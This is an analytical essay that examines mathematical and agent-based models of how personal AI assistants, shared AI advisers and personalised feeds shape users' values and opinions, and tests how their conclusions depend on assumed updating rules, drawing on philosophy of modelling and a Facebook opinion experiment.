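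Tomašev and colleagues conclude that such principles pull users towards a common point but don't slow their adaptation. That is true while circumstances stay the same. But their equations also imply, though they don't draw this conclusion, that if circumstances keep moving in one direction and the principles stay fixed, the user falls further behind for as long as the drift continues. In the example, she ends up about halfway between the principles and what circumstances favour, so she moves at only half the speed of circumstances. After 500 steps circumstances have moved by 1.0 and she is about 0.5 behind, compared with 0.08 without the principles. A developer could avoid this by revising the principles often enough.

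The assistant can also filter what the user learns about her circumstances. If it selects half of that information according to its record of her, her circumstances influence her half as strongly, the record influences her somewhat more, and her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

In all these versions the world moves regardless of what people think. Tomašev and colleagues also try a version in which institutions partly follow the population, so that E moves towards people's average values at a speed κ, as well as drifting under outside pressure. If assistants slow people down, they now slow institutions down too, an effect the paper calls double stagnation. The speed of change becomes

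v ÷ (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

When κ equals w, institutions move at half of full speed without assistants, a third with α = 0.1, and a seventh with α = 0.5.

The usual measure of harm, the gap between users' values and E, barely reflects this. Users are only 0.027 behind E at α = 0.1 and 0.034 behind at α = 0.5, because E itself has slowed down. A researcher who measured how well people's values fit their institutions would therefore find little wrong, even though the society had almost stopped changing.

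### Finding the ingredient that carries the result

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift a pair's total error always rises with α, so in their model any AI influence is worse than none. This result follows from an assumption about what the assistant knows, and isn't a finding about AI influence in general. The model assumes that the record M changes only in response to V. Because the user follows the world and the record follows the user, the record is always the furthest behind, and any pull towards it makes the user lag further behind the world.

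The model also contains nothing that could offset this drawback. Because M is always further behind than V, the assistant does every delegated task slightly worse than the user would have. The model leaves out the possibility that a real assistant might be quicker or better informed than its user.

One way to test whether this ingredient carries the result is to replace it and leave everything else alone. Tomašev and colleagues don't consider an assistant that learns from the world directly, so the formula and figures for that case are a new calculation on top of their equations. Let the assistant learn from the world at speed μ:

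dM/dt = λ(V − M) + μ(E − M)

The extra term has the same form as the one for the developer's principles, except that it points at present circumstances instead of a fixed document. Setting both speeds to v as before and solving for the lag gives

lag = v(λ + μ + α) ÷ (αμ + w(λ + μ))

With μ = 0 this is the original formula. The other rows show what happens as the assistant learns faster, with v, λ and w unchanged:

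| Assistant's learning speed, μ | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

The effect of α reverses when μ passes w. An assistant that learns from the world faster than its user is ahead of her, so more influence reduces her lag. If the two learn equally fast, α makes no difference. The table also shows that an assistant slower than the user can still be mostly harmless. At μ = 0.02, less than half the user's speed, about four fifths of the extra lag at α = 0.5 is gone.

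Through this mechanism, AI influence slows adaptation only when the AI learns about the world more slowly than the person it influences. It isn't obvious whether this is true of real assistants. They can search the web, and their training covers far more than one user's history. But much of that training data is old, and an assistant can know the news without knowing which values suit it. For example, it could be up to date about data breaches and still assume that Ana doesn't mind them.

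Tomašev and colleagues prove that if everyone faces the same circumstances and friends influence each other equally, the population's average follows the same path whatever the friendship network looks like. The friends' effects on each other cancel out in the average because one gains whatever the other loses.

The distance between V and E depends on whether E drifts steadily. By default, E moves at random in the simulation, and V lags less when E keeps doubling back. For a single pair without friends or exploration, the typical distance is then about 0.006 at α = 0, 0.009 at α = 0.1 and 0.015 at α = 0.5. The distance still increases with α, but it is a small fraction of the distance under steady drift.

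Putting exploration back reverses the direction. The default exploration is small on each scale, but across 60 scales it adds up to a random change of about 0.008 per step, nearly four times the drift. The typical distances become 0.026, 0.021 and 0.020, so the pair with the strongest assistant now fits its circumstances best. The record averages the user's past, so pulling her towards it cancels some of her random changes. Tomašev and colleagues report a related result in an appendix, where a weak pull combined with a lot of exploration led to low scores. Their theorem leaves exploration out. So even for an assistant that knows only the past, "less influence is better" holds when the world is drifting in a consistent direction and the user changes mostly in response to it. An assistant that remembers last year might help a user who changes her mind every week for no particular reason.

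### A remedy that needs to know the answer

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull weakens while the user is out of step with her circumstances and recovers once she has caught up:

dα/dt = −η × α × (distance from V to E)² + r × (α₀ − α)

Here α₀ is the normal strength of the pull, η sets how strongly a mismatch weakens it, and r sets how quickly it recovers. With η = 1 and r = 0.05, for example, a lasting distance of 0.8 would lower α from 0.8 to about 0.06. In the paper's simulation of a shock, users with a constant α of 0.8 stayed near their old values, while users with an adaptive α moved away from them.

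In the model, weakening the pull isn't enough if the record keeps updating slowly. The record stays near the user's old values and starts pulling her back toward them once α recovers. The second version therefore also speeds up λ while the distance is large.

Both versions take the distance from V to E as an input. The simulation stores this distance as a number, but a real assistant would need a measure of how far its user's values are from the right ones for her situation, which no one can currently provide. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and say a real system would have to approximate the distance with proxy signals, but they don't say which.

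The mismatch between the user and the assistant's record, which the assistant can at least estimate, would be a poor guide to when the remedy is needed. Immediately after a shock, when the user is furthest from E, the mismatch is zero because neither she nor the record has moved. It grows as she starts to adapt, but a strong assistant holds her close to its record. After a shock of 0.8, the mismatch peaks at about 0.14 with α = 0.1 and at only 0.06 with α = 0.5, so the signal is weakest where the remedy is most needed. Complaints, corrections and expressions of regret might work better, although a user may be unhappy for reasons unrelated to outdated values.

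An assistant with a good proxy for how far Ana was from the right values would soon learn the direction as well, as a child finds a hidden object from being told "warmer" and "colder". It could then update its record directly towards E, which is the case where μ is above zero. If μ were 0.1, adaptive alignment would do harm, because cutting α from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the lag from 0.023 to 0.030. A developer might still prefer an assistant that only steps back, because steering people towards values it has worked out for them is a much larger power, and the developer may not trust it to get the direction right.

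It is also unclear why α should recover at all. In the theorem's setting the pull has only drawbacks, so the best policy is to switch it off permanently. Most of the reasons for wanting a stable, personal assistant are not in the model.

### Who decides which change is good

In all these results, a user's slowness to follow E counts as a loss. The model has no way to distinguish healthy change from harmful change, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a strong tie to past values might protect people from changes such as an erosion of human rights protections.

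The problem starts with the definition of E as the values that bring a person the most benefit under present conditions. Suppose a new government rewards people who report on their neighbours and makes life difficult for those who value privacy. On Ana's scale, E drops from 9 to 1. Under the model, Ana would count as badly adapted for as long as she kept valuing privacy.

Most of the model's lessons then reverse. An assistant that learns quickly from the world helps her conform faster. Adaptive alignment weakens her tie to her old values just after the shock, when she might need it most. Fixed principles become more attractive because they hold users back indefinitely, which was previously a drawback.

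A record of the user's own past views protects her much less than fixed principles do. Under steady drift her lag is constant, so her views change in the same way as everyone else's, only later. The delay is the lag divided by the speed of the drift, which comes to 20 steps without an assistant, 40 with α = 0.1 and 120 with α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, the assistant therefore gives her 100 more steps before she holds the views the government wants, and by then its record of her views has shifted to match them.

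Developers can't avoid this problem by choosing the right value of α, because the same value helps in one case and harms in the other. They need some view about which changes people should resist. This is harder to form under double stagnation, where E depends partly on what people already think. If a population's values shape its institutions, and those institutions then define which values fit, a good fit shows only that the values and institutions agree.

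### What philosophers think such models teach

Philosophers of science have asked how models of imaginary people can teach us about real ones. Sugden (2000) approached the question in *Credible Worlds* as an economist who builds such models himself. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling asked readers to scatter two kinds of coin over a board of 64 squares, leave some squares empty, and move any coin if fewer than a third of its neighbours matched it. Sharply divided neighbourhoods appear even though the rule lets a coin stay where only a third of its neighbours match.

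Sugden points out that this is a result about coins on a board, and that logic alone doesn't get from there to cities. The step is inductive, like expecting Cleveland to be segregated because Baltimore and Detroit are. He sets out three forms it can take:

- Explanation: the cause produces the effect in the model, and both occur in the world, so the one probably explains the other there.
- Prediction: the cause produces the effect in the model, and the cause occurs in the world, so we should expect the effect.
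- Abduction: the cause produces the effect in the model, and the effect occurs in the world, so the cause is probably at work.

Schelling could use his model to explain an observed pattern, because American cities were visibly segregated and there was evidence that many people had at least mild preferences of this kind. Tomašev and colleagues can't do this yet, since they offer no observations of assistants slowing down their users' adaptation. They can only use their model to predict, which requires the cause to be present in the world. In their model, the cause is an influential adviser that learns about the world more slowly than its user. If real assistants aren't like that, the prediction rests on a false premise, even if the mathematics is sound.

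Sugden thinks we can have more confidence in the inductive step if the result survives changes to the model, and if the model describes a world that could be real. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as such people would. The model's assumptions also have to be consistent with each other, so it shouldn't treat people as highly intelligent in one equation and unintelligent in another. By that standard, the assistant here is slightly odd, because it is persuasive enough to change what people value but knows only what one person used to think. It is more believable as a description of one component, such as a memory of preferences attached to a better-informed system, and the conclusions are safer if they apply only to that component.

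Other accounts require less resemblance between a model and the world. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, Grüne-Yanoff argues that many scientific models have no established connection to an actual target and concern merely possible processes. He distinguishes five ways of learning from such models. The version with μ above w is a counterexample to the claim that more AI influence must slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that real assistants speed up anyone's adaptation.

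Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that toy models are meant to give individual scientists understanding. They distinguish models embedded in a well-confirmed theory, such as a simplified planetary system in Newtonian mechanics, from autonomous models, which are not. Autonomous models sometimes give only an understanding of how something could happen. The model of users and assistants is autonomous, because its linear pull is a convenient assumption about persuasion and not an established law. A developer who works through it may well come to understand why a stale record is dangerous, but that feeling of understanding would be just as strong if people didn't behave as the model assumes.

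*Probing Possibilities* (2019) compares toy, minimal and exploratory models and argues that they teach us what could exist as well as what does, so we shouldn't judge them mainly by how well they fit a particular system. *It's not a game* is more favorable to toy models, arguing that they can be accurate representations if their users interpret them properly, because they trade precision for generality. The work on μ helps with that interpretation. The model is almost certainly wrong as a prediction that assistants will double their users' lag. It could well be accurate as the more general claim that a source that is behind you holds you back in proportion to its influence, which would apply to people as much as to software.

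### What reproducing a pattern proves

Modellers often support a mechanism by showing that it reproduces known real-world patterns. *Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024) does this for a pragmatist theory of how societies change their values. The theory treats values as tools for noticing and solving moral problems. When existing values can't deal with a new problem, new values may emerge, as sustainability did in the 1980s in response to environmental damage.

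In their agent-based model, a society uses technologies to meet its needs, and the technologies cause moral problems as a side effect. The society notices a problem if it has a relevant value or if the problem becomes severe enough. It can then change its values temporarily, change them permanently or invent a better technology. De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times with different settings and looked for four phenomena:

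- Values are always present and fairly stable.
- Societies differ in how open they are to change.
- Moral revolutions, in which values change radically in a short time, sometimes happen.
- Societies get locked in to technologies they consider unacceptable, which is a different kind of lock-in from the value lock-in discussed so far.

All four appeared, and six of the seven hypotheses about when they would appear held up. The exception was the hypothesis that lock-in would come from value change combined with little innovation. In two of the three combinations of settings that produced lock-in, the society was highly innovative.

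Producing all four phenomena supports the pragmatist theory less than it seems to. De Wildt and van de Poel didn't compare the model with real data or a rival theory, and a pattern that most theories can reproduce doesn't favour any of them. Suppose the pragmatist theory had a 90% chance of producing all four phenomena and a rival had an 80% chance. Seeing all four would then shift even odds between the two to only 9 to 8 in favour of the pragmatist theory.

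The choice of patterns matters too. De Wildt and van de Poel started with a list of seven phenomena. They dropped moral progress and the coexistence of different values because these would have needed a different kind of model, and merged three others into one. They added the stability of values only after noticing that values could disappear from their model, which seemed undesirable. They then showed that societies in the model with short memories for their values cope badly with moral problems, and took this as a reason why real values last. The explanation may be right, but stability was not an independent test of the model, because they chose it after seeing how the model behaved. They report all this openly in a note.

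They also say it is often difficult to tell whether a pattern comes from the pragmatist theory or from other assumptions they needed to make the program run. For example, their model can't produce the familiar kind of lock-in, in which people keep using a bad technology although a better one is available, because its societies always choose an acceptable technology if there is one. That rule isn't part of the pragmatist theory, so the failure isn't evidence against the theory, and a success that depended on such a rule wouldn't be evidence for it. The only way to tell which successes come from the theory is to change the added rules one at a time, as with μ.

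The same caution would apply if researchers found that people with AI assistants adapt slowly. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a lag of 0.08 can come from a user who learns at the default speed and has an assistant with α = 0.1, or from a user with no assistant who learns half as fast. The two would recover from a shock at similar rates, since the slowest part of the lag takes 46 steps to shrink by 63% in the first case and 40 in the second. Researchers could tell them apart by switching off the assistant's memory for a random half of its users. Provided that removed the assistant's pull towards their past, the lag in that half would fall to 0.04 if the assistant was the cause and stay at 0.08 if it wasn't.

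## Testing whether a result survives a different account of how people update

Tomašev and colleagues tested their model by changing its numbers. They varied the assistant's pull α together with its refresh speed λ, then with the influence of friends, then with the user's own learning speed w. This is a sensible check, but it has a blind spot. For a single pair in a steadily drifting world, their formula for the lag can be rewritten as

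lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

A larger λ lowers this for any positive values of the other parameters. A fast refresh would therefore come out better in every run, however many sets of values were tried, because every run uses the same formula, which assumes a linear pull towards the assistant's record.

Structural sensitivity is how much a result depends on the form of a model's equations, as distinct from the numbers put into them. Testing for it here means replacing the updating rule and keeping everything else the same. Tomašev and colleagues list linear updating among their model's structural simplifications, separately from the parametric ones, and say that polarisation or backfire effects might strengthen or weaken the lock-in they found. They also sketch a version with bounded confidence, but apply it only between a user and her friends, so the assistant's pull stays linear.

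Two worked cases show how much a result can depend on the assumed account of how people update. Both are new calculations based on published models.

### The lock-in loop with averaging

In the lock-in theorem of Qiu and colleagues, users and an AI adviser add up precisions, so evidence that goes round the loop gains weight each time, and above a threshold of trust the group never reaches the truth. Suppose instead that people average. Each user's belief is a fixed share τ2 of the adviser's last report, and the rest is the running mean of her own measurements. The adviser does the same with a share τ1 for the average of its users' beliefs:

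user's new belief = (1 − τ2) × own running mean + τ2 × adviser's last report

adviser's new report = (1 − τ1) × own running mean + τ1 × users' average last belief

Now substitute the adviser's line into the user's line and subtract the true value μ from everything, so that each quantity becomes an error. For the average user this gives

error in two steps' time = (1 − τ2) × error of users' running means + τ2(1 − τ1) × error of adviser's running mean + τ1τ2 × error now

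The three weights add up to 1. Running means of honest measurements converge on μ, so the first two terms shrink towards zero. The last term is the error from two steps earlier multiplied by τ1τ2, which is below 1 unless both trusts are exactly 1. Once every running mean is within 0.01 of the truth, for example, any part of the group's error above 0.01 is multiplied by at most τ1τ2 every two steps. Everyone therefore converges on the truth as long as trust is less than total in at least one direction.

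| Both trusts | Old error left after one circuit | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.4% | practically none | practically none |
| 0.90 | 81% | 0.5% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 98% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Users get stuck only in the last row, because there nobody uses their own measurements. The condition for lock-in also no longer depends on the number of users, so a larger population is no closer to it.

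Under both the original model and the averaging rule, a user's belief is a weighted average of her own evidence and the adviser's belief, but the weights change over time only in the original model. There, people add precisions, so the weight of the circulating evidence eventually grows by a fifth per step (with 101 participants and both trusts at 0.12), while the weight of Ana's own evidence grows by one measurement per step. Her running mean accounts for 17% of her belief at step 10 and about 0.03% at step 50. Under averaging with the same trust of 0.12, it accounts for 88% at every step.

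"Trust" therefore means different things in the two models. In the original model, it is how much the user discounts the adviser's stated confidence, and even a heavily discounted adviser can take over the user's belief if its confidence grows fast enough. In the averaging version, it is the share of the user's belief that comes from the adviser. If users in a survey rated their trust at 12%, we could not tell which of the two the survey had measured.

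Lock-in returns even under averaging if the shares that users and adviser give to their own evidence both shrink by, say, a tenth at every step, because later measurements then hardly count. It doesn't return if either side keeps a fixed share. So we need to find out whether real users' own evidence, taken as a whole, keeps its share of their beliefs however long they use an assistant. The effect of a single new measurement can't show this, because it shrinks under both rules as a user averages the measurement with all her earlier ones. The effect of a change in her running mean can. With both trusts at 0.12, a 10-point rise in that mean alone raises her belief by 8.8 points under averaging, at step 10 or at step 50. If she adds precisions, it raises her belief by 1.7 points at step 10 and by about 0.003 at step 50.

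With both trusts at 0.12, averaging has the drawback of being slow. Users who average make little use of what a hundred other people have measured, and they need about 510 rounds to get as close to the truth as the locked-in group typically ends up. For most of those rounds, the users who double count are more accurate, though far too confident. Anyone who cares about accuracy over a few dozen rounds might prefer the rule that locks in.

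### A slow and a fast assistant under three rules

The second case uses the model of a user and her personal assistant. The world drifts at v = 0.002 per step, and the user learns from it at w = 0.05. The question is whether the assistant should refresh its record of her slowly (λ = 0.01) or quickly (λ = 0.1). The formula for the linear-pull row comes from Tomašev and colleagues, and the other two rows are new.

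| How the user responds to the record | Slow refresh, λ = 0.01 | Fast refresh, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pull, α = 0.1 | 0.44 behind | 0.08 behind |
| Bounded confidence, α = 0.1, limit 0.1 | 0.04 behind | 0.08 behind |
| Repulsion, strength 0.05 | 0.16 ahead | 0.02 behind |

All six numbers come from the same balance as before. Once things settle, the record trails the user by v ÷ λ, which is 0.2 for the slow assistant and 0.02 for the fast one, and what she learns from the world has to cover her own 0.002 per step plus whatever the assistant takes away:

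0.05 × lag = 0.002 + backward pull of the assistant

Under linear pull, the slow assistant pulls her back by a tenth of 0.2, which is 0.02 per step. The world has to pull her forward by 0.022 per step, so she trails it by 0.022 ÷ 0.05 = 0.44. The fast assistant pulls her back by only 0.002 per step, which gives the same lag of 0.08 as before.

Under bounded confidence, a user ignores anything more than 0.1 away from her own position. The slow assistant's record is 0.2 away, so it has no effect on her, and her lag is 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04, the same as without an assistant. The fast assistant's record is more accurate, at 0.02 away, so it still influences her and holds her back just as it does under linear pull.

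The slow assistant makes the user's lag worse before she starts to ignore it. If user, record and world start from the same point, she stays within range of the record for about 220 steps, and her lag reaches 0.23. She then stops listening, and about 60 steps later her lag is back to about 0.05.

With repulsion, the assistant's record pushes her forwards instead of pulling her back. The slow assistant's record, 0.2 behind her, pushes her forwards by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per step, five times the world's speed of 0.002. She settles where the world pulls her back by the surplus of 0.008, which is 0.008 ÷ 0.05 = 0.16 ahead of it. This corresponds to someone so irritated by reminders of her old opinions that she adopts new ones before there is any reason to. The fast assistant's record pushes her by only 0.001 per step, so the world's pull supplies the other 0.001 and she stays 0.02 behind it.

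So the fast refresh leaves her closer to present circumstances under linear pull and repulsion, but twice as far away under bounded confidence. Varying α, λ, v and w within the linear model could not have revealed this reversal.

The result also depends on the numbers chosen within each rule. If the bounded-confidence limit were 0.3 instead of 0.1, she would listen to both assistants and the row would be the same as for linear pull. With a limit of 0.01, she would ignore both, and the refresh speed would make no difference to her. With a limit of 0.1, she starts listening when the refresh speed λ passes 0.002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.02. Her lag is greatest just above that speed, at 0.24, because she is listening to a record that is almost 0.1 out of date. A team that raised its refresh speed from 0.01 to slightly over 0.02 would make her lag six times as large, and would need to raise it a good deal further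 to undo part of the harm.

Repulsion has a different hazard. The stability proof by Tomašev and colleagues assumes that every parameter is positive, and repulsion makes α negative. Whether a disturbance dies out depends on their characteristic equation, which for a single pair is

x² + (α + λ + w)x + λw = 0

Disturbances fade only if the middle coefficient is positive, so the strength of repulsion must stay below λ + w. That limit is 0.15 for the fast assistant and 0.06 for the slow one. A strength of 0.05 is close to the slow assistant's limit, and its user approaches her resting point in swings of about 290 steps each. At 0.07 the swings would grow until she hit the end of the scale. The entry "0.16 ahead" is therefore much more fragile than the others in the table.

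The reversal also depends on what counts as success. Under bounded confidence, the slow assistant leaves the user's own values more up to date but does her delegated tasks worse, because it does them according to its record. That record is 0.24 behind the world (its distance from the user plus hers from the world), against 0.10 for the fast assistant. If the user still delegated as often as the model's default settings imply, which is 82% of the time with the slow assistant, the pair's total score would be about 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for the fast one.

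### Whether personalised feeds polarise

Researchers have already faced this problem with social media. Around 2011, the worry spread that personalised feeds would trap people in filter bubbles and drive political camps apart. Politicians including Barack Obama later repeated it. Technology companies disagreed, and Mark Zuckerberg said that showing people an article from the opposite side could deepen polarisation.

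*The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) shows that personalisation can increase or reduce polarisation, depending on how people update their opinions. In reinforcement models, people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking to someone who agrees with them, because they give each other new arguments for the same view. Personalisation produces more of these conversations, so it increases polarisation. In rejection models, people average their opinions with those close to their own and move away from those that are very distant. Personalisation reduces polarisation in these models because it prevents the encounters that drive people apart. The most extreme users meet others who are slightly less extreme and gradually draw them back towards the middle.

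Both rules could be partly true. Keijzer and Mäs think some mixture probably describes online communication best, but point out that there are too many possible mixtures to choose one without data. The field experiments they review don't settle the question. In one, content from the other political side softened people's feelings towards that side without changing their opinions. In another, people shown strongly opposing content became more extreme. When researchers paid Facebook users to leave the platform for about a month before the 2018 US midterm elections, those who left did not end up with less extreme opinions about President Trump than those who stayed.

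Structural choices other than the updating rule also matter. Keijzer and Mäs describe a version of Robert Axelrod's model of cultural change in which people send each message to all their contacts at once rather than to one contact at a time. This seemingly minor change makes the population more fragmented and leaves more people isolated.

The same two researchers, with Andreas Flache, then tried to measure the rule. In *Polarization on Social Media* they write it so that the difference between attraction and repulsion becomes a matter of numbers. Put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. In slightly simplified notation, a person who meets a view at some distance moves towards it by

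shift = p × distance − q × distance²

Here p is the pull of the argument when the difference is small, and q is how quickly the pull weakens with distance. When q is zero, this is linear pull. When q is larger than p, the shift turns negative beyond a distance of p ÷ q, so people move away from the argument.

Before collecting any data, they simulated 50 people who each met only those with the nearest opinions, and varied how many people that included. When each person met few others, the level of disagreement at which people began to push each other's opinions further apart hardly mattered, unless it was very low. When each person could meet about 80% of the population, the result depended heavily on that threshold. If it was high, everyone eventually agreed. If it was lower, the population split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale. Only a narrow range of settings fell between these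 two outcomes.

### What the Facebook experiment measured

In February 2020 the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands who were interested in politics. They wanted people with strong views because repulsion, if it exists, should appear only at large disagreements, and a random sample would contain few of those. Each participant marked a position on a slider for two topics, development aid and tax deals with multinationals. After a short unrelated task, they read a screenshot of a Facebook post of 100 to 200 words for or against, then marked their position again. They also marked where they thought the post stood, which let the researchers measure its distance from the participant's own position.

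In October 2020 the researchers recruited another 272 people in the same way. This time the posts were short statements written by the February participants, each shown with the writer's party. As a control, about a third of the new participants saw no post on one of the topics.

| | p (standard deviation) | q (standard deviation) | Repulsion starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, straight after reading | 0.209 (0.103) | 0.259 (0.152) | 81% of the scale |
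| February group, a week later | 0.482 (0.221) | 0.663 (0.321) | 73% |
| October | 0.176 (0.136) | 0.356 (0.212) | 49% |

The last column is p ÷ q. (The paper's text gives 0.221 and 0.276 for the first row, which barely changes where repulsion starts.) With the first row's values, on Ana's scale from 0 to 10, a post 5 points away from her would move her about 0.4 points towards it, and a post 9 points away would move her about 0.2 points in the other direction. Repulsion would occur only between people near opposite ends of the scale.

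The researchers regard the February results as good support for attraction that weakens with distance and as weak evidence for repulsion. That may slightly overstate the support for the distance term, because the data hardly distinguish the model that includes it from plain linear pull. The two models scored 143.3 and 143.4 respectively on predicting held-out answers. Adding the wording of the post improved the score to 147.9. In that model, people at the far right of the political scale moved away from posts phrased in terms of harm and fairness, regardless of how much they had agreed with them beforehand, and towards posts phrased in terms of loyalty, authority and purity. A week later, when only 62 people answered the follow-up, the wording no longer improved the predictions, although the opinion changes had, if anything, grown.

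In October, the opinions of people who had read a post did not clearly change more than those of people who hadn't. The researchers conclude that this did not strengthen their belief in the February results.

They then put the February estimates back into the simulation and ran it 10,000 times. Larger bubbles now always went with less polarisation, because encounters that pushed people apart were too rare to outweigh those that drew them together. On these estimates, weakening personalisation would reduce polarisation. Keijzer and Mäs had derived the opposite from rejection models. The fitted rule also includes rejection, but the result changed because rejection starts at a different distance.

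How secure is this result? A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives the tipping point. Suppose opinions start evenly spread, anyone can meet anyone, and each shift is small. An average meeting then narrows the spread of opinions if

p × average squared distance > q × average cubed distance

For two random points on a scale from 0 to 1, these averages are 1/6 and 1/10. The spread therefore narrows at first if p ÷ q is above 0.6, and widens if it is below. The February estimates, 0.81 and 0.73, are above this threshold, while the October estimate, 0.49, is below it. The October estimate is too uncertain to show that open feeds would polarise people, since neither p nor q is clearly different from zero. But the reassuring forecast relies on the February experiment alone, and the October experiment can't rule out polarisation.

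The simulation also makes the forecast look more certain than the estimates justify. To account for uncertainty in p and q, the researchers drew new values from the estimated range at every meeting. Over thousands of meetings these draws average out, so each run behaves much like a run at the central estimate with some noise added. Drawing one pair of values and keeping it for a whole run would have represented uncertainty about which rule people follow, and some of those runs might well have ended in polarisation.

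The paper names other ways the simulation could give misleading results. Opinions in the simulation start out evenly spread, although real debates often start out divided. Everyone speaks equally often, although people with extreme views tend to post more. Facebook's advertising system also chose who saw the recruitment notice, which may have biased the study. Supporters of the green party GroenLinks were heavily over-represented.

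Under the fitted rule, two people who agree exactly have no effect on each other, whatever values p and q take. The rule therefore leaves out reinforcement, the mechanism behind the original worry about filter bubbles. This probably doesn't undermine the conclusion here, because reinforcement would also make personalisation worse. The rule omits bounded confidence too; the researchers wrote down a version of it but could not make a valid statistical comparison with their own rule.

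These estimates give some reason to take linear pull seriously for small differences. On a scale from −1 to 1, the slow assistant's record is 0.2 behind its user, a tenth of the scale, and the February estimates reduce the pull at that distance by about 12%. With α = 0.1, this reduction gives lags of 0.39 for the slow assistant and 0.08 for the fast one, close to the linear-pull row in the table of lags. The evidence is not strong, because a smooth curve fitted across the whole scale would hide a sharp cut-off at the limit of 0.1, a twentieth of the scale, and because reading one post by a stranger is not much like getting daily advice from software that remembers what you used to think.

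### What agreement between models is worth

Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how much more to trust a result when several different models produce it. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins argued that no model of a natural population can be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists should study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree on a result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

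Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that it isn't obvious why agreement among false models should be evidence of anything. If modellers knew that at least one of their models was true, anything all the models implied would also have to be true, but they generally know that all of them are false. The models may agree because they share a simplification. Levins's slogan depends on the word "independent", and Orzack and Sober doubted that anyone had explained what it means for models to be independent.

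The assistant model illustrates their point. A fast refresh does better than a slow one in its solved equations, its simulation with 1,000 pairs, and its versions with filtered information and responsive institutions. But in all of them the assistant moves its user by linear pull. The agreement follows from the mathematics, so it would hold even if real people ignored outdated advice. It therefore can't be evidence that people follow linear pull, and adding more models with the same rule wouldn't change that.

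In 2006, the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg defended a more modest version of Levins's idea. He argued that comparing models shows which shared structure produces a result, and that we should expect the result wherever that structure is present and nothing else interferes. Researchers need separate evidence that the structure is present in a particular case. The comparison is still useful because it tells them which assumption to test, though it probably won't satisfy someone who hoped that robustness could replace data.

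Under all three rules in the table of lags, the record trails its user by v ÷ λ. This lag doesn't depend on how she responds to the record, so a developer can rely on the result without knowing which rule people follow. But the result requires the record to close a fixed fraction of the gap at each step, which all three rows assume. If an assistant instead asked its user about her values every 100 steps and copied down her answers, the record would trail her by anywhere from 0 to 0.2, depending on when she last answered.

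The fast refresh does better under two of the three rules, but that doesn't mean it has a two-in-three chance of being the better choice. The three rules are the ones that researchers have found interesting enough to write down, and adding a fourth or fifth could change the count without anyone having learned anything new about users.

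## Replacing the assumed updating rule with language-model agents

Instead of assuming an updating rule, a modeller can use a language model to simulate the people. The program prompts each copy of the model with its character's current beliefs and what that character has just heard, and the copy generates the character's new beliefs. The modeller doesn't have to choose between linear pull and repulsion, and the simulated people can respond to the content of an argument, which an equation can't do. But the copies still change their answers in some regular way, and that regularity is an unwritten updating rule that comes from the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

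### The simulation behind the lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind to support their theorem that a group sharing an AI adviser can lock in to a false belief. Its 100 agents all ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Their starting opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on political spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis.

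In every round, each agent consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which read the agent's opinion and opinions from the group and picked the one closest to its own view. The program then prompted the agent for an updated belief in fewer than ten words. The prompt described the authority as having expertise and set the agent's trust with a phrase such as "moderately high". GPT-4.1 scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 whose ends were extreme statements. On the Ginsburg topic, the average score rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 in 200 rounds, with hardly any spread remaining. On all four topics the agents ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across 8 runs.

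Convergence alone is weak evidence for the theorem, because many rules produce it, including DeGroot averaging. Even if each of 100 agents copied a randomly chosen member in every round, two agents' opinions would have only a 13% chance of tracing back to different starting statements after 200 rounds (0.99 to the power of 200). Neither rule involves the runaway confidence that causes lock-in in the theorem. The language-model agents also took no measurements and received no new facts, so the simulation couldn't show whether a settled group resists evidence. Qiu and colleagues list this as a question for later simulations.

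Averaging alone can't move a group from 0.5 to 0.9, however. The prompt probably contributed, since it instructed agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. Those instructions discourage answers in the middle of the scale, but they don't explain why every agent chose the same end. Double counting might explain that, by amplifying a small initial majority. Or GPT-4.1-nano might have a default position on Ginsburg that every agent drifts towards when the program repeatedly prompts it to reconsider.

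These last two explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the simulation | If the loop causes the convergence | If the model's default opinion does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the authority and ask agents to reconsider alone | Opinions stay spread out | Opinions still converge |
| Start most agents on the other side | The group ends on the other side | The group ends where it did before |
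| Use a model with a different default | The end point hardly changes | The end point moves |

Every design that Qiu and colleagues describe includes an authority or a tutor, so they have no result for the first row. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the convergence the loop caused. The control isn't hard to add. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which also uses language models as both the people and the assistant, includes discussions among the simulated people alone.

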